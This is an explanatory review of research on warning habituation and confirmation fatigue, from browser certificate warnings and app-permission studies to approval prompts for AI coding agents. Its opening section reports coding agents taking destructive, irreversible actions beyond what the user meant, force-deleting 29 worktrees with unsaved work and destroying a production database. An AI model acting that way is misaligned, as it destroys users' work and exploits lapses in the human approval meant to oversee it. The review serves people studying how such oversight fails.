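# Warning Habituation and Confirmation Fatigue: How Often Software and AI Agents Can Ask Before People Stop Checking

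## What are warnings and confirmation prompts meant to do?

A warning is a message about a possible harm. Some warnings only inform, like the label on a bottle of bleach. Others block the person until they make a choice, like the page a browser shows before a site whose identity it cannot verify. A confirmation prompt is a request that a person approve or reject a specific action before it happens. Designers use both when the person may have information the software lacks, such as whether the site is really the bank's or whether anyone still needs the file. But people who have seen the same message many times tend to stop reading it. Confirmation fatigue is the loss of scrutiny as requests for approval accumulate, whatever its cause. Writers on AI agents usually call it approval fatigue. The problem is decades old, but it has become more pressing with AI agents, programs in which a language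 model chooses and carries out actions for a user, because an agent may ask for approval dozens of times in a day.

In *The Day My AI Agent Deleted 29 Git Worktrees*, Gaubert (2026) describes a small accident of this kind. Gaubert, a software developer, worked every day with Claude Code, a coding agent that writes and runs code on the developer's machine and shows each command before running it. The agent had been reliable for weeks, and Gaubert had got used to approving its commands without reading them. Around 30 worktrees (separate working copies of one project) had piled up, and several held changes that existed nowhere else. Gaubert asked the agent to remove a single stale one. It used the "--force" option, which makes the version-control program delete a worktree even if it has unsaved changes. Then it offered to clean up the others that were no longer needed. Gaubert answered, "Yeah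 go ahead," expecting it to pick out the obvious junk and perhaps show a list. The agent ran a loop that force-deleted all 29, including the unsaved work.

Gaubert had agreed to a sentence, but the agent ran a command that did much more than the sentence suggested. Looking at the command would have shown the difference.

### Notice, understand, judge, act

A permission prompt is a confirmation prompt that grants access or authority. For coding agents, *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a question put to the developer during the work, asking whether the agent may run a command, change a file or reach an outside resource. The answer can cover more than one action. Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, lets users allow an action once or for the rest of the session. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a prompt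 from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which needed to replace one word in one file. The prompt showed a dense shell script and included an option to stop asking about "sed -i", a command that can rewrite any file the agent can reach. The user could approve only that edit or, with a single keypress, every later edit of that type as well.

The three kinds of message require different responses. The warning on a bleach label works only if the reader sees it, understands the danger and puts on gloves. A confirmation prompt requires the user to decide on one action immediately, while a permission prompt may require a decision on actions that nobody has proposed yet.

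In each case the reader has to notice the message, understand it, judge whether the danger is real and act on that judgment. Warning researchers describe this process in more detail in the communication–human information processing model (C-HIP), which has attention near the start and behavior at the end. A failure at any step makes the message useless, and failures at different steps look much the same from outside.

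Prompts from agents are harder to understand than those from most software. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most approval prompts in commercial agents consist of a raw command on a single line. Zhong and colleagues give the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks like routine installation, but approving it authorizes whatever code the script contains. A developer can therefore read the prompt with full attention and still not know what they are agreeing to.

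Judging takes knowledge from outside the prompt. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) suggests five questions to ask before approving a command one did not write:

- Which exact files, account or host does it touch?
- Does it name its target, or rely on a broad wildcard?
- Can the operation be reversed?
- Could it print a password or key?
- Would a read-only command give the same information?

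Gaubert's loop fails the second and third questions because it ran over every folder in the directory and "--force" removed the one safeguard against permanent loss. But the questions take time, and a person who faces a hundred prompts in a day will not ask all five about each one. The questions also don't cover whether the operation fits the task the developer delegated. Salerno and colleagues point out that the developer must decide this as well as what the operation will do. A safe command can still be overreach, meaning that it goes beyond what the user asked for.

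In a second accident, the user was paying attention but misjudged the action. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, reported how the engineer Alexey Grigorev lost the live database behind a course website while working with Claude Code. Grigorev explains in Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?* that the permission prompts were switched off. The agent proposed in conversation to run "terraform destroy", which deletes everything listed in a file describing the site's servers. Grigorev considered the idea and found it sensible because he believed the file listed only some newly created duplicates, but the agent had meanwhile unpacked the real production file into the same folder. A permission prompt showing the words "terraform destroy" would have added no new information, since Grigorev had already considered that command.

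Acting on a doubt can also interrupt the user's work, and the design of the prompt determines how much. In Claude Code, if a user answers no and adds a comment, the agent tries something else. If the user answers no without a comment to a prompt from the main conversation, the agent's turn stops. The more a refusal interrupts the work, the more tempted users are to approve. Anthropic's security documentation nonetheless makes users responsible for reviewing proposed commands before approving them, which assumes that all four steps take place.

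### Four causes of a careless approval

There are at least four reasons someone might approve a harmful request without examining it: habituation, tiredness, a reasoned belief that the prompt is a false alarm, and trust in the machine. The distinction matters because a remedy for one may not work for the others.

Habituation is a weakening of the response to a stimulus because it is repeated, as when people stop hearing a refrigerator hum. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) describe it as a filter that saves an organism's energy for things that might be relevant by ending its response to things that have led to nothing relevant in the past. Habituation requires no decision or awareness, so people may not know it has happened. Vance and colleagues argue that asking them about it is therefore of little use, and researchers have turned to brain scans and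 eye tracking instead.

Habit and habituation are easily confused. A habit is a learned routine that a cue triggers because the routine has worked before, such as pressing Enter when a dialog appears so that work can continue. Psychologists class this as associative learning because it links an act to a result. Habituation is nonassociative, meaning that the response to a stimulus weakens without the person linking the stimulus to anything. Vance and colleagues place habituation at the attention end of the C-HIP model and habit at the behavior end. Either can occur without the other. People can stop noticing a status banner that requires no click without forming any routine around it, and a person may see a dialog clearly while already dismissing it out of habit. Changing the color might make people notice the banner again without changing the habit of dismissing the dialog.

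Tired people respond less to everything, including prompts they have never seen before, which lets researchers distinguish tiredness from habituation. In *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects*, Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues (2020) scanned people's brains while showing them 20 security warnings and 20 ordinary software screens, six times each in random order. Scattered among these were 20 more software screens that appeared only once. Tiredness should weaken the response to these new screens too, whereas habituation should leave it stronger than the response to the repeated ones.

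The term "fatigue" blurs this distinction. Kirwan and colleagues note that "warning fatigue" is sometimes another name for habituation. Zhong and colleagues connect approval fatigue with decision fatigue, in which a person is worn down by having to make too many choices. Readers therefore can't reliably tell from the word "fatigue" in a paper's title which cause its evidence supports.

A person may also have good reason not to read a prompt. A developer who has examined forty requests to run the test suite, all harmless, can reasonably expect the forty-first to be harmless. The developer is making an inference, usually a correct one, rather than failing to pay attention. That inference should change with new evidence. A developer who learns that a malicious package is circulating should start reading again, whereas there is no obvious reason the news would undo habituation. Whether skipping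 prompts is wise depends on how rare the danger is and how much effort reading takes.

Trust in the machine is about the agent, while the belief just described is about the prompt. With coding agents the two usually go together, because an agent that seldom errs will produce prompts that seldom matter. They can differ when the agent does something new, since forty harmless test runs are very weak evidence that a forced deletion is safe. Gaubert extended that trust to a new kind of action anyway. Gaubert attributes the rubber-stamping to the agent's weeks of good behavior and partly to the conversation itself. The offer was casual, referred back to what the two had just done, and, unlike an ordinary dialog box, gave the impression that the agent understood what was wanted.

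Real cases mix these causes. Gaubert names trust and may well be right, but weeks of similar command previews could also have produced habituation, which Gaubert would have had trouble noticing. People also monitor automation less closely when they are busy with something else, as *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) notes in reviewing earlier research. Salerno and colleagues advise designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference. For example, an agent might infer that a user always wants to allow deletions when the user was only tired.

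### Hits, misses and false alarms

Three terms from the study of alarms are useful for counting these failures. A hit is a prompt that appears when something is wrong, and a false alarm is one that appears when nothing is wrong. A miss is a harmful action that goes ahead without a prompt. All three describe what the system does, not how the person responds.

A hypothetical coding agent shows 100 prompts in a week, five of which concern harmful actions. It also runs two harmful actions without a prompt. The table shows the week for two readers.

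| Event | Prompts shown | Careful reader approves | Careless reader approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit (harmful action, prompt appears) | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| False alarm (harmless action, prompt appears) | 95 | 95 | 90 |
| All prompts | 100 | 95 | 95 |
| Miss (harmful action, no prompt) | 0, though 2 actions run | no chance to refuse | no chance to refuse |

The click-through rate, the share of warnings that people dismiss in order to proceed, is 95% for both readers. Adherence, the share of warnings after which people take the safe course, is 5% for both. Yet the careful reader stopped all five harmful actions that came with a prompt, while the careless reader stopped none of them and blocked five pieces of legitimate work. The careless reader's result would not be unusual, because someone who rejected five of the 100 prompts at random would let all five harmful ones through about 77% of the time.

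Higher adherence alone doesn't solve the problem either. A person who rejected every request would score 100% but get no work out of the agent. Review quality depends on both the share of harmful requests the person rejects and the share of harmless ones they reject by mistake. A log of approvals alone is not enough to calculate either share, because someone has to identify the harmful requests by examining them afterwards or planting some on purpose.

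Companies tend to publish the approval rate because they have it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. It grants that most of these prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, but takes the rate as a sign that many users are clicking reflexively. They may be, but if 3% of the requests deserved refusal, perfect reviewers would also approve 97%. The company adds that users reject far more of the plans an agent submits. This is only weak evidence of reflexive approval, since a developer may reject a plan merely because they would prefer a different approach, while very few people have preferences about how an agent lists the contents of a folder.

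### From product labels to agents

Research on warnings began outside computing, with product labels, safety signs, and alarms in control rooms and cockpits. Advertising researchers also studied repetition, but with the opposite aim. Most of them accept a theory in which familiarity first makes an advertisement more effective ("wear-in") and further repetition then makes it less effective ("wear-out"). Kirwan and colleagues observe that warning researchers describe no early phase in which repetition helps.

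People can ignore a label on a bottle, but a browser dialog interrupts what they are doing and stays on the screen until they answer. Phone permissions then made the answer lasting by giving apps continued access. Early Android phones listed everything an app might use before installation, while later versions ask when the app first needs the camera or contacts. Cookie notices brought similar requests to nearly every website.

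All of this also applies to agents, whose prompts are harder to judge. A browser warning concerns one site and a phone permission concerns one resource, so a patient user could in principle learn what each means. An agent writes a new command at each step, and *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) notes that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself. For example, uploading a file can be harmless or a serious leak, depending on what the agent copied into it ten steps earlier. Commercial agents still rely heavily on asking the user. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) reports that the only alternative they offer is often an automatic reviewer, a model that decides for the user and that the user may have little or no control over.

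## Does attention to a warning fade when it is repeated?

Attention to a warning fades quickly when the warning is repeated. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) scanned people's brains while showing them security warnings. Activity in the visual processing areas dropped sharply at the second showing and kept falling with later ones. Two showings are too few to build a routine or tire anyone, so habituation is the natural explanation for the early drop.

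Someone who knows a warning well may pay it less attention and still respond correctly, just as a driver can obey a stop sign without studying it. Brain scans alone therefore can't show whether repetition makes people less safe. That requires experiments in which people can make the wrong choice, and researchers have run several.

### How the brain damps a repeated warning

The usual explanation comes from dual-process theory, which the psychologists Groves and Thompson published in 1970. Vance and colleagues apply it to warnings. When a person first sees a warning, the brain forms a model of it. When something similar appears later, the brain automatically and unconsciously compares it with the model. If the two match, the brain responds less, and the person relies on the model instead of examining the screen. Each further match stabilizes the model and weakens the next response.

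Changing the warning can undo some of this. The new version does not match the model, so the response grows again, which psychologists call sensitization. Time without the warning also helps, because the model fades like any other memory. After a day, the match is poorer and the warning looks somewhat new, but the model has not disappeared, so the theory predicts only a partial recovery.

The theory also suggests a remedy, the polymorphic warning, whose appearance changes each time it is shown. These changes should keep the brain from forming a stable model of the warning. Vance and colleagues therefore expected attention to fall more slowly with polymorphic warnings than with static ones. They also expected attention to recover more overnight, since a weak model should fade faster. Their experiments confirmed the slower fall but not the larger recovery.

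Researchers still disagree about why the response weakens. The nerve cells involved may need time to recover after firing, which is different from the person being tired. Or higher areas of the brain may predict what is about to appear, so the brain responds weakly to what it expected. Vance and colleagues think both probably contribute. If expectation plays a part, how often a warning appears should matter as well as how many times a person has seen it, and a familiar but rare warning might still get some attention.

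### What scanners and eye trackers can show

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen, which rises and falls with the activity of nearby nerve cells. It measures this signal in cubes about 3 mm across, so researchers can see which regions of the brain respond. When people look at the same picture again, the signal in some regions shrinks. Neuroscientists call this repetition suppression and treat it as a sign of habituation.

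However, a weaker signal doesn't show what the person understood or would have done. It may partly reflect quicker recognition of a familiar picture, which would be harmless. The conditions are also unusual, because participants lie still in a noisy machine with pads around their heads and answer by pressing buttons. A reliable signal requires many repetitions, whereas real security warnings are fairly rare.

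Eye trackers record fixations, the brief moments when the eye rests on one spot. People make fewer fixations on pictures they have seen before, even when they don't consciously recognize them. Eye tracking gives much finer timing than fMRI, costs less, and works at an ordinary desk. But it can't show whether people understood what they looked at, since they can look at a sentence without taking it in.

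Researchers have also measured habituation by tracking the mouse, which they can do over the internet. People tend to move the cursor across a dialog faster when they are paying less attention to it. Anderson and colleagues found that their polymorphic warning resisted habituation better than a conventional one in both a brain-scanner experiment and a mouse-tracking experiment. A later journal article, *From Warning to Wallpaper* (Anderson, Vance and colleagues, 2016), describes a scanner experiment with 25 people and a mouse-tracking experiment with 80 people on their own computers. The scanned participants again showed less habituation to the polymorphic warning in brain regions related to attention.

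### Five days in the scanner

These early scans covered a single session, so they couldn't show whether a night's rest restores attention or whether a changing warning loses its novelty. Vance, Kirwan and colleagues (2017), in *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs*, scanned the same people on five consecutive days while tracking their eyes. Vance and colleagues reported the experiment again in 2018, alongside a field experiment.

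Sixteen people aged 19 to 29 took part, and a scanner malfunction left 15 with usable data. For each participant, the team randomly divided 40 security warnings into two sets of 20, and each warning appeared four times a day. The static warnings always looked the same, while the polymorphic warnings appeared in a different variant each time, for example with a red background or a brief shake. The team mixed in 100 images of ordinary software, for a daily total of 260. Each image stayed on the screen for three seconds while the participant rated how severe its content was. Twenty of the software images were new each day, which provided a check on tiredness like the one Kirwan and colleagues later used.

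Attention fell within each day, as brain activity declined with each repetition in six regions, including the visual processing areas on both sides. Brain activity also fell from day to day, most clearly in the insula, a region deep in each half of the brain. The average number of fixations on an image dropped from 9.1 on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth, a fall of about 19%. More than half of that drop had happened by the second day.

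Attention partly recovered overnight. Within a day, each repetition reduced fixations by about 0.25, so the three repetitions after the first showing reduced them by about 0.76. Participants regained an average of about 0.37 fixations overnight, or roughly half the loss. The remaining loss is consistent with the decline over the whole week, which averaged about 0.44 fixations a day. The scans also showed recovery in nearly every relevant region on days two to four, but no significant recovery on day five. In the eye-tracking data, overnight recovery appeared to shrink over the week, but the scans showed no reliable trend of that kind.

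Changing the appearance of the warnings (making them "polymorphic") slowed the decline in attention but didn't stop it. Within a day, participants made about 0.31 fewer fixations with each repetition of a static warning and about 0.20 fewer with each repetition of a polymorphic one. Attention to polymorphic warnings therefore fell about a third more slowly within a day, and about a fifth more slowly over the whole week. These figures compare rates of decline rather than total fixations because people couldn't fixate on the animated variants while they were moving.

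Vance and colleagues had expected attention to polymorphic warnings to recover more overnight, but neither the scans nor the eye tracking showed this. The benefit apparently came from attention fading more slowly during use, and a break from the warnings helped about equally with both designs.

The sample of fifteen young adults from one university was small, but a pilot study had found such a large effect of repetition that the team calculated four participants would be enough to detect it. The small sample is more of a concern for the difference between static and polymorphic warnings, which is subtler and wasn't covered by that calculation. Participants also saw 160 warning images a day, far more than anyone would see in ordinary use.

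In the 2017 paper, Vance and colleagues conclude that people habituate because the brain reacts this way automatically, not because they choose to be careless. The scans support this explanation for how people look at warnings, but don't establish it for how they click, because nobody in the scanner had anything to approve or refuse. Participants still rated 99.8% of the images, so they hadn't stopped processing them, and the study doesn't show whether they would have made worse decisions.

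### Three weeks of app permissions

To find out, Vance and colleagues set up an Android app store and told students that it had nothing to do with the research team. Each weekday for three weeks, the store offered ten little-known apps from a new category. The students had to install three on their own phones and rank them. When they chose an app, the store listed the permissions the app requested, and they could go ahead or cancel.

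The researchers had told the students beforehand to refuse any app that asked to do one of four things:

- charge purchases to their credit card
- delete their photos
- record audio at any time
- sell their browsing data

The students had to pass a quiz on this list before starting. The instructions included a warning that they could lose their course credit if they reviewed too many dangerous apps. At least one of the first three apps a student chose each day requested a forbidden permission, and each app after those three had a 50% chance of doing so.

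The study began with 134 students, and the analysis covers the 102 who continued for at least seven days. The store showed 55 of them the same static warning every time. The other 47 saw a polymorphic warning, which had 16 variants over the three weeks, with a new set of four every four days. The students saw an average of about 4.7 warnings per weekday, a far more realistic rate than in the scanner. Together they saw 7,248 warnings, of which 2,695 listed a forbidden permission.

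Both groups began by refusing 87% of the risky apps. By the end, the polymorphic group refused 76% and the static group 55%. The researchers had planted the dangerous requests, so these figures are the share of harmful requests that people stopped. The analysis left out the harmless requests, so it doesn't show whether either group also became less likely to refuse apps needlessly.

The decline was gradual but compounded over the roughly 70 warnings each student saw. In the team's statistical model, each additional warning reduced the odds that a student would refuse a risky app by about 2.7% with the static design and about 1.2% with the polymorphic one. The model also suggests that a break of a day or more about doubled the odds of refusing the next risky app, but this result is borderline because it reaches the usual 5% threshold only in a one-sided test. As in the scanner experiment,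 changing the warning's appearance did not increase recovery after a break.

The students still knew which permissions were dangerous. In a survey at the end, they rated their concern about the forbidden ones at 6.0 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.0 for the harmless ones. Ignorance therefore can't explain why students in the static group were letting nearly half of the risky apps through.

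Besides habituation, a "crying wolf" effect could explain the result. Nothing bad happened to students who installed a risky app, so they may have learned that the warnings were empty. Vance and colleagues reply that this was true of both groups, yet the polymorphic group kept refusing risky apps far more often than the other group.

This reply works for the 21-point gap between the groups. Both had the same experience of harmless warnings, so that experience alone can't explain why one did better. But the polymorphic group also dropped 11 points, and that loss could come from habituation, disbelief or boredom with a three-week task. Even the gap might not be due only to automatic attention. Everyone in the polymorphic group reported noticing that the warnings changed, and a dialog that looks new may give people a conscious reason to read it again. The experiment shows that appearance affected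 decisions, but not how much of the effect was involuntary.

The setting may also have affected the size of the decline. The students were told exactly what to refuse, quizzed, and threatened with losing course credit, which probably made them adhere more closely than people who hadn't seen the list. More than a third of the warnings were genuine, whereas most everyday prompts are false alarms. People who almost never see a dangerous request might become careless faster, though this experiment didn't test that.

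The students also differed greatly. The number of warnings, the design and the breaks together explained only about 10% of the variation in whether students refused risky apps. Adding stable differences between individuals raised this to about 35%. A designer therefore can't predict from the averages how a particular user will behave after 70 warnings.

### How many showings does it take?

Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2014), in *Harder to Ignore?*, tested this more directly by varying how many times people saw a dialog before its message changed. They recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and asked them to answer as many pop-up dialogs as possible by clicking "Yes". At some point a line in the dialog changed to say that they could click "No" to finish early, which gave anyone who read it a good reason to click "No".

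Bravo-Lillo and colleagues changed the message in a dialog after people had answered one, three or twenty dialogs, or had spent 150 seconds answering them. They report that more exposure cut the share of people who responded to the new message by a factor of about three. They also tested attractors, which are changes to a dialog that draw the eye to the information that matters. Two of the attractors required people to interact with the changing line before they could answer, and with those two, the share who responded did not fall as exposure increased.

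In *Replication*, a different team, Busse, Fahl and colleagues (2019), repeated part of the experiment with the original software. They tested the plain dialog and one of the two resistant designs, in which people had to swipe the cursor across the line before the "Yes" button would work, but left out the 150-second condition. The percentages below give the share of people who clicked "No" the first time the message invited them to, calculated from the counts reported for both experiments.

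| Dialogs seen before the change | Plain, 2014 | Plain, 2019 | Swipe, 2014 | Swipe, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 28% | 58% | 55% |
| 3 | 40% | 22% | 58% | 44% |
| 20 | 21% | 15% | 55% | 37% |

With the plain dialog, the share roughly halved between one and twenty dialogs in both experiments, so the decline replicated, but the starting level did not. Busse and colleagues suggest that the pool of online workers may have changed over the years, for instance by becoming more experienced with research studies.

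The swipe design looks less resistant to repetition in 2019 than in 2014. It still did better than the plain dialog at every level, but the share of people who responded fell from 55% to 37%. Making people touch the text evidently helps, although the claim that this makes a dialog immune to repetition rests on the original experiment.

More than half of people in 2014 and almost three quarters in 2019 missed the message after just one dialog. Repetition made more people miss it, but it can't account for most of those early failures. The researchers had told people to work fast, and a person who is rushing may skip the text of a dialog they have hardly seen before. Anyone who measures attention only at the end of a long series of prompts will attribute to repetition some carelessness that was there from the start.

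Busse and colleagues then ran a second version in which mistakes appeared to cost money. Participants were to accept messages signed by the University of Bonn and refuse those signed "Unknown". In two of the three conditions, each correct acceptance added 2.5 or 10 cents to a bonus of up to 50 cents, and accepting an unknown message wiped out the bonus. Everyone could still collect the full amount afterward. The analysis covered 1,236 people.

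The share of wrong choices was 12 to 14 percentage points lower when people had money at stake than when they were offered no bonus. Among people using the plain dialog, seeing twenty dialogs beforehand rather than one raised that share by about 16 points. The prospect of losing less than a dollar therefore offset most of the effect of repetition. People who have seen a dialog many times seem able to regain some of their lost attention when they have a reason to.

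Repetition may not account for all 16 points, however. Busse and colleagues tried to keep the frequency of dangerous messages similar before and after the test began, so the twenty-dialog group later saw unknown signatures much less often than the one-dialog group, for whom about half of the later messages were dangerous. The twenty-dialog group had thus seen more dialogs and had less reason to expect trouble, and the design can't separate the two effects. Participants also had nothing to do but answer dialogs, whereas in ordinary life a dialog interrupts another task.

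### Ordinary notifications can wear out a warning

In all of these experiments, people grew used to the warning itself or to a dialog with the same layout. But most of the boxes people dismiss have nothing to do with security. According to dual-process theory, the brain compares a new stimulus with models of similar ones, so if a rare security warning looks like a common notification, people may already be habituated to it the first time it appears. Psychologists call this carry-over generalization.

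Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2019), in *The Fog of Warnings*, tested this with 600 Mechanical Turk workers. Participants had ten seconds to sort each picture of Batman as animated or photographic, and their bonus appeared to shrink with every error. After each picture, a small box showed their score, and they had to click "continue" to go on. At some point a security message appeared in place of the score box. The researchers had led participants to believe they were loading real outside websites, so the message seemed to come from one of those sites.

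Each participant saw only one security message. Half saw it after their first picture, before any score box had appeared, and the others saw it after their fifteenth picture, having dismissed 14 boxes. Two of the messages, a website's request for the user's location and a request to install a browser add-on, closely resembled the score box. Two others looked quite different and concerned saving a program or opening a spreadsheet with macros, small programs that can carry malicious code. The table shows approximately how many people accepted each request, calculated from the odds that Vance and colleagues report.

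| Security message | Looks like the score box? | Accepted with no earlier boxes | Accepted after 14 boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share location | Yes | 25% | 46% |
| Install add-on | Yes | 25% | 39% |
| Save program | No | 3% | 3% |
| Open spreadsheet with macros | No | 13% | 8% |

Acceptance rose only for the messages that resembled the score box. People also answered those messages faster after 14 boxes, with the average time for the location request falling from about 4.2 seconds to about 3.1. In the survey afterward, participants who received the add-on request late were much more likely to say they hadn't noticed it than those who received one of the distinctive messages late.

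To check for tiredness, the team showed some participants a picture of a yellow duck instead of a security message. If sorting pictures had worn people out, those who saw the duck late should have responded differently from those who saw it early. The two groups' reaction times and mouse speeds did not differ significantly, so general fatigue is an unlikely explanation for the responses to the location and add-on requests.

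The evidence is stronger for the location request than for the add-on request. The 14 boxes multiplied the odds of accepting the location request by about 2.6 (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 5.6). For the add-on request, the estimate was about 2.0, but its interval (0.9 to 4.2) includes 1, which would mean no effect. The add-on result is statistically significant only because the team used a one-sided test.

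The contrast between similar and distinctive messages is also less clear than the table suggests. Vance and colleagues treat the reaction times for saving a program as unchanged, but their analysis shows a decline with a p-value of 0.021. The distinctive messages also differed from the others in content as well as appearance. A request to save a program makes little sense to someone sorting pictures of Batman, and hardly anyone accepted it even at the start. People may have refused it because it was out of place, not because its design drew their attention. A better test would present the same request in two designs.

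Vance and colleagues acknowledge that participants may instead have learned the task. After 14 score boxes, a person knows where the button is and that pressing it brings up the next picture. That is closer to a habit than to habituation, and the duck result can't rule it out, since a habit of clicking on boxes wouldn't necessarily extend to a duck. The distinction may matter little to warning designers in this case, because both explanations predict that a serious warning will be less effective if it looks and works like the trivial boxes around it.

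A basic rule of interface design is that programs should look consistent, because this makes software easier to learn. Companies such as Apple and Microsoft encourage it in their published guidelines. But this consistency may also lead people to dismiss warnings they have never seen.

Coding agents could have this problem severely. Most of their approval prompts show a raw command on a single line, so a request to list files looks much like a request to delete them. The Batman experiment used browser messages, so its numbers may not carry over to developers reading commands. But if the effect does, a developer who has approved forty harmless test runs will already be habituated when the agent first asks to force a deletion.

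## How often do people heed warnings in everyday use?

People heed some everyday warnings nine times out of ten and dismiss others more than half the time. The best evidence comes from browsers, which can record how people respond to warnings during their own browsing rather than in an experiment. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) analyzed 25,405,944 warnings that Firefox and Chrome showed in May and June 2013. They used telemetry, the usage statistics that a browser sends to its maker if the user agrees.

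The study covered malware, phishing and certificate warnings. A malware warning appears when a site may infect the visitor's computer, and a phishing warning appears when a site tries to trick people, for instance into typing their password on a fake bank page. For both, the browsers check addresses against a list Google maintains. These two warnings are so rarely false that almost nobody should click through them.

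Certificate warnings are harder to judge. When a browser opens an encrypted connection, the site presents a certificate, a digital document in which an issuer vouches for the site's identity. The browser shows a warning if the certificate has expired, names a different site or comes from an issuer the browser doesn't trust. Someone may be intercepting the connection, but the cause is often a badly configured site, and the browser usually can't distinguish the two. Akhawe and Felt call these SSL warnings, after the encryption protocol. The table shows the click-through rates they found.

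| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Most people therefore turned back at every kind of warning except Chrome's certificate warning. Laboratory studies had suggested that people heed warnings much less often. In a 2009 study, between 55% and 100% of participants continued past certificate warnings, depending on the browser and the site. Those warnings were older designs, but the laboratory setting also affected the results. When another team repeated the study, 46% of participants said they had clicked through because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task.

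A click-through rate can be low because people didn't notice the warnings, rather than because they obeyed them. Firefox's first counting code included certificate warnings that appeared inside a frame within a page, where users might not notice them. Including these warnings lowered the measured click-through rate from 33.0% to 4.3%. Akhawe and Felt corrected the code, but the corrected figure covers only 10,976 warnings in pre-release versions of Firefox, compared with 16.7 million in Chrome.

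### Why did Chrome's users click through twice as often?

The number of clicks required may not explain the 37-point gap between Chrome and Firefox on certificate warnings. Getting past one took three clicks in Firefox and one in Chrome, but for malware and phishing warnings Chrome required two clicks and Firefox one, and Chrome's users still clicked through more often. About 85% of the people who reached Firefox's final certificate dialog confirmed it. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people may decide once, when they first see a warning, and that another click rarely changes their minds.

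The warnings also looked different, with Firefox's showing a policeman and using the word "untrusted" in its title. This probably explains some of the gap, but the browsers' malware and phishing warnings looked different too, and the browsers were only 9 to 16 points apart on those.

Some of the gap may come from warnings that users could not skip. Chrome had a built-in list of sites, including Google, PayPal and Twitter, where it never let users past a certificate error. Unskippable warnings made up 20% of Chrome's certificate warnings and 1% of Firefox's, and the click-through rates exclude them. If people are especially careful on such sites, Chrome's rate omits many warnings they would have heeded. On the extreme assumption that nobody would have clicked through these warnings, the omission could account for up to 15 of the 37 points.

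The browsers also handled repeat visits differently, so the same behavior, with the same risk, could produce different click-through rates. When a user clicked through a certificate warning, Firefox by default stored a permanent exception and stopped showing the warning for that site. Chrome kept no lasting record, so the warning came back on later visits. Akhawe and Felt give the example of someone who encounters two sites with faulty certificates, leaves the first, and visits the second nine times. This person sees two warnings in Firefox and clicks through one, a rate of 50%, but sees ten in Chrome and clicks through nine, a rate of 90%.

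Differences between the two groups of users probably explain only a few percentage points of the gap. Within Firefox, though, Linux users clicked through 34.8% of phishing warnings, compared with 8.9% for Windows users, although Linux gives no extra protection against a fake login page. Akhawe and Felt suspect that technically skilled people are more willing to override warnings, but the pattern didn't hold for every warning they studied.

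### How long should a browser remember a decision?

Weinberger and Felt (2016), in *A Week to Remember*, randomly assigned Chrome users to six rules for how long the browser would store an exception after they overrode a certificate warning. They counted 1,614,542 warnings and measured a "regret rate", which is how often people who had overridden a warning turned back when it reappeared after the exception expired.

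| Chrome remembers the decision for | Adherence | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|
| One browser session | 56% | 16% |
| One day | 63% | 16% |
| Three days | 67% | 17% |
| One week | 70% | 21% |
| One month | 74% | 26% |
| Three months | 75% | 26% |

Remembering users' decisions for three months instead of one session raised adherence by 19 percentage points without changing the warning. A complete redesign of Chrome's certificate warning had raised it by 25 points. The result helps explain why Chrome's adherence had stayed below Firefox's even when Google showed Firefox's exact warning in Chrome.

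Much of the increase may come from how overrides are counted. Someone who visits a misconfigured site every day and always clicks through adds many overrides to the count if the browser stores each one briefly, but only one or two if it stores them for longer. Longer storage therefore raises adherence even if nobody reads more carefully. Weinberger and Felt hope that removing needless warnings will also make people take the remaining ones more seriously, but the adherence rate can't separate that effect from the drop in repeat overrides.

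Storing exceptions for longer also prolongs the effect of a mistake. If someone is intercepting the connection, a user who clicks through once gets no further warning until the exception expires. The higher regret rates suggest that some people would have changed their minds sooner if Chrome had warned them again, although the measure also counts people who turned back for an unrelated reason, such as a distraction.

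Weinberger and Felt chose one week because they were willing to accept at most five more points of regret. They also made Chrome forget an exception as soon as the site presented a valid certificate, because the earlier error might have come from an attacker on another network. Google released the new rule in September 2015. People heeded about 72% of the next 9.3 million warnings and clicked through the other 28%, compared with a click-through rate of 70% in 2013.

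Few users knew how long Chrome would remember their decision. When Google asked, 49% of the Australians and 60% of the Americans said they didn't know. The same trade-off applies to coding agents that offer to remember an approval for the rest of a session, and their users may be just as unsure what they have agreed to.

### Trusting the site over the warning

Chrome's users clicked through almost a quarter of malware warnings. False alarms can't explain this, since nearly all the warnings were correct, but users may have believed they were false. Chrome showed a malware warning even when a reputable site merely loaded an advertisement from an address on the malware list, whereas Firefox blocked the advertisement and showed no warning.

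In *Your Reputation Precedes You*, Almuhimedi, Felt and colleagues (2014) checked whether the site behind each of 3,875,758 Chrome malware warnings was already in the user's browsing history. People clicked through 25.4% of the warnings about sites they had visited before and 13.1% of those about new sites.

The team then asked nearly 1,400 online workers what they would do in imagined situations. In the basic version of one survey, 37% said they would continue past a malware warning to YouTube, compared with 3% for an obscure blog. Many reasoned that a site they used every day without trouble must be safe. One wrote, "I'd assume that the malware block is in error." That reasoning is sensible but mistaken, because attackers can break into a reputable site or put malware in its advertisements.

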